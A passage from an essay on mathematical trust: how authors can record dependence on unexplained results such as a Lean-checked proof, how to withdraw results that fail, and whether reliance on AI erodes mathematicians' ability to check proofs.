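A commenter on Persiflage's post pointed out that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians accept it. The cases differ, because people wrote that proof and understood the parts they wrote. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but a serious gap remained until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004. Group theorists have developed a useful habit of saying when a theorem depends on the classification and looking for ways to avoid it. László Babai's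 fast method for comparing networks relied on the classification when he announced the method in 2015, and László Pyber soon showed how to remove that dependence.

An author who uses an unexplained result can record:

- the exact formal statement, including which version of the hypothesis it covers
- the version of the proof file, and which checkers accepted it
- whether her work uses only the statement or also a step from inside the proof
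- any other proof that would still support her conclusion if this one failed

She should put the dependence in the theorem itself, where people who quote it will see it. This matters in Lean too, because if she imports the complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the list of axioms behind her own theorem will contain only Lean's three standard ones and won't show that she used the hypothesis. She can instead state her theorem as "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then …" and use the imported proof in a separate last step. Her conditional theorem would then still hold if that proof failed. On Lean Zulip, Tao foresaw similar papers, with one intricate argument in Lean and the lemmas it borrows listed as axioms.

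Such records make it possible to withdraw a result properly. Suppose theorem B uses an unexplained result A, and theorems C and D both use B, but D also has a second proof. If A fails, B and C lose their support, but D still has its second proof. Somebody also has to tell the people who relied on A. In 2020, Jodi Schneider and colleagues published a study of citations to a clinical trial report that a journal had retracted for false data. Of the 112 citations made after the retraction that they could assess, 107 did not mention it. A company that adopts a cipher because of an unexplained security proof should keep a list of the products that use the cipher and make sure it can be replaced in each one.

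### Keeping the skill to check

Even when Lean has checked a proof, someone has to read the definitions, notice that Hooley's result requires a different version of the hypothesis, and find a counterexample when they suspect a claim is false. People learn to do these things largely by working through proofs, and AI makes that work less necessary.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that such skills can fade quickly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found growths in 28 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change came within months. The study was not randomised, though, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

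Mathematicians have no comparable figures, but some are worried. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that Timothy Gowers has warned about an erosion of expertise. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) argues that people cannot achieve any of the goals of mathematics unless they have ample opportunity to study and think about it. AI systems may also depend on people who do this, since Tao observes that the systems learned from theories that mathematicians spent centuries rewriting into a clear form.

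AI-written explanations may help less than they seem to. Tao thinks a proof can be written too smoothly, so that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Human writers tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Tao recalls struggling through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain as a frustrated young mathematician, and says this was how he came to understand how Bourgain thought. A supervisor could preserve some of that struggle by asking a student to prove one lemma from an AI's proof before reading the AI's version.
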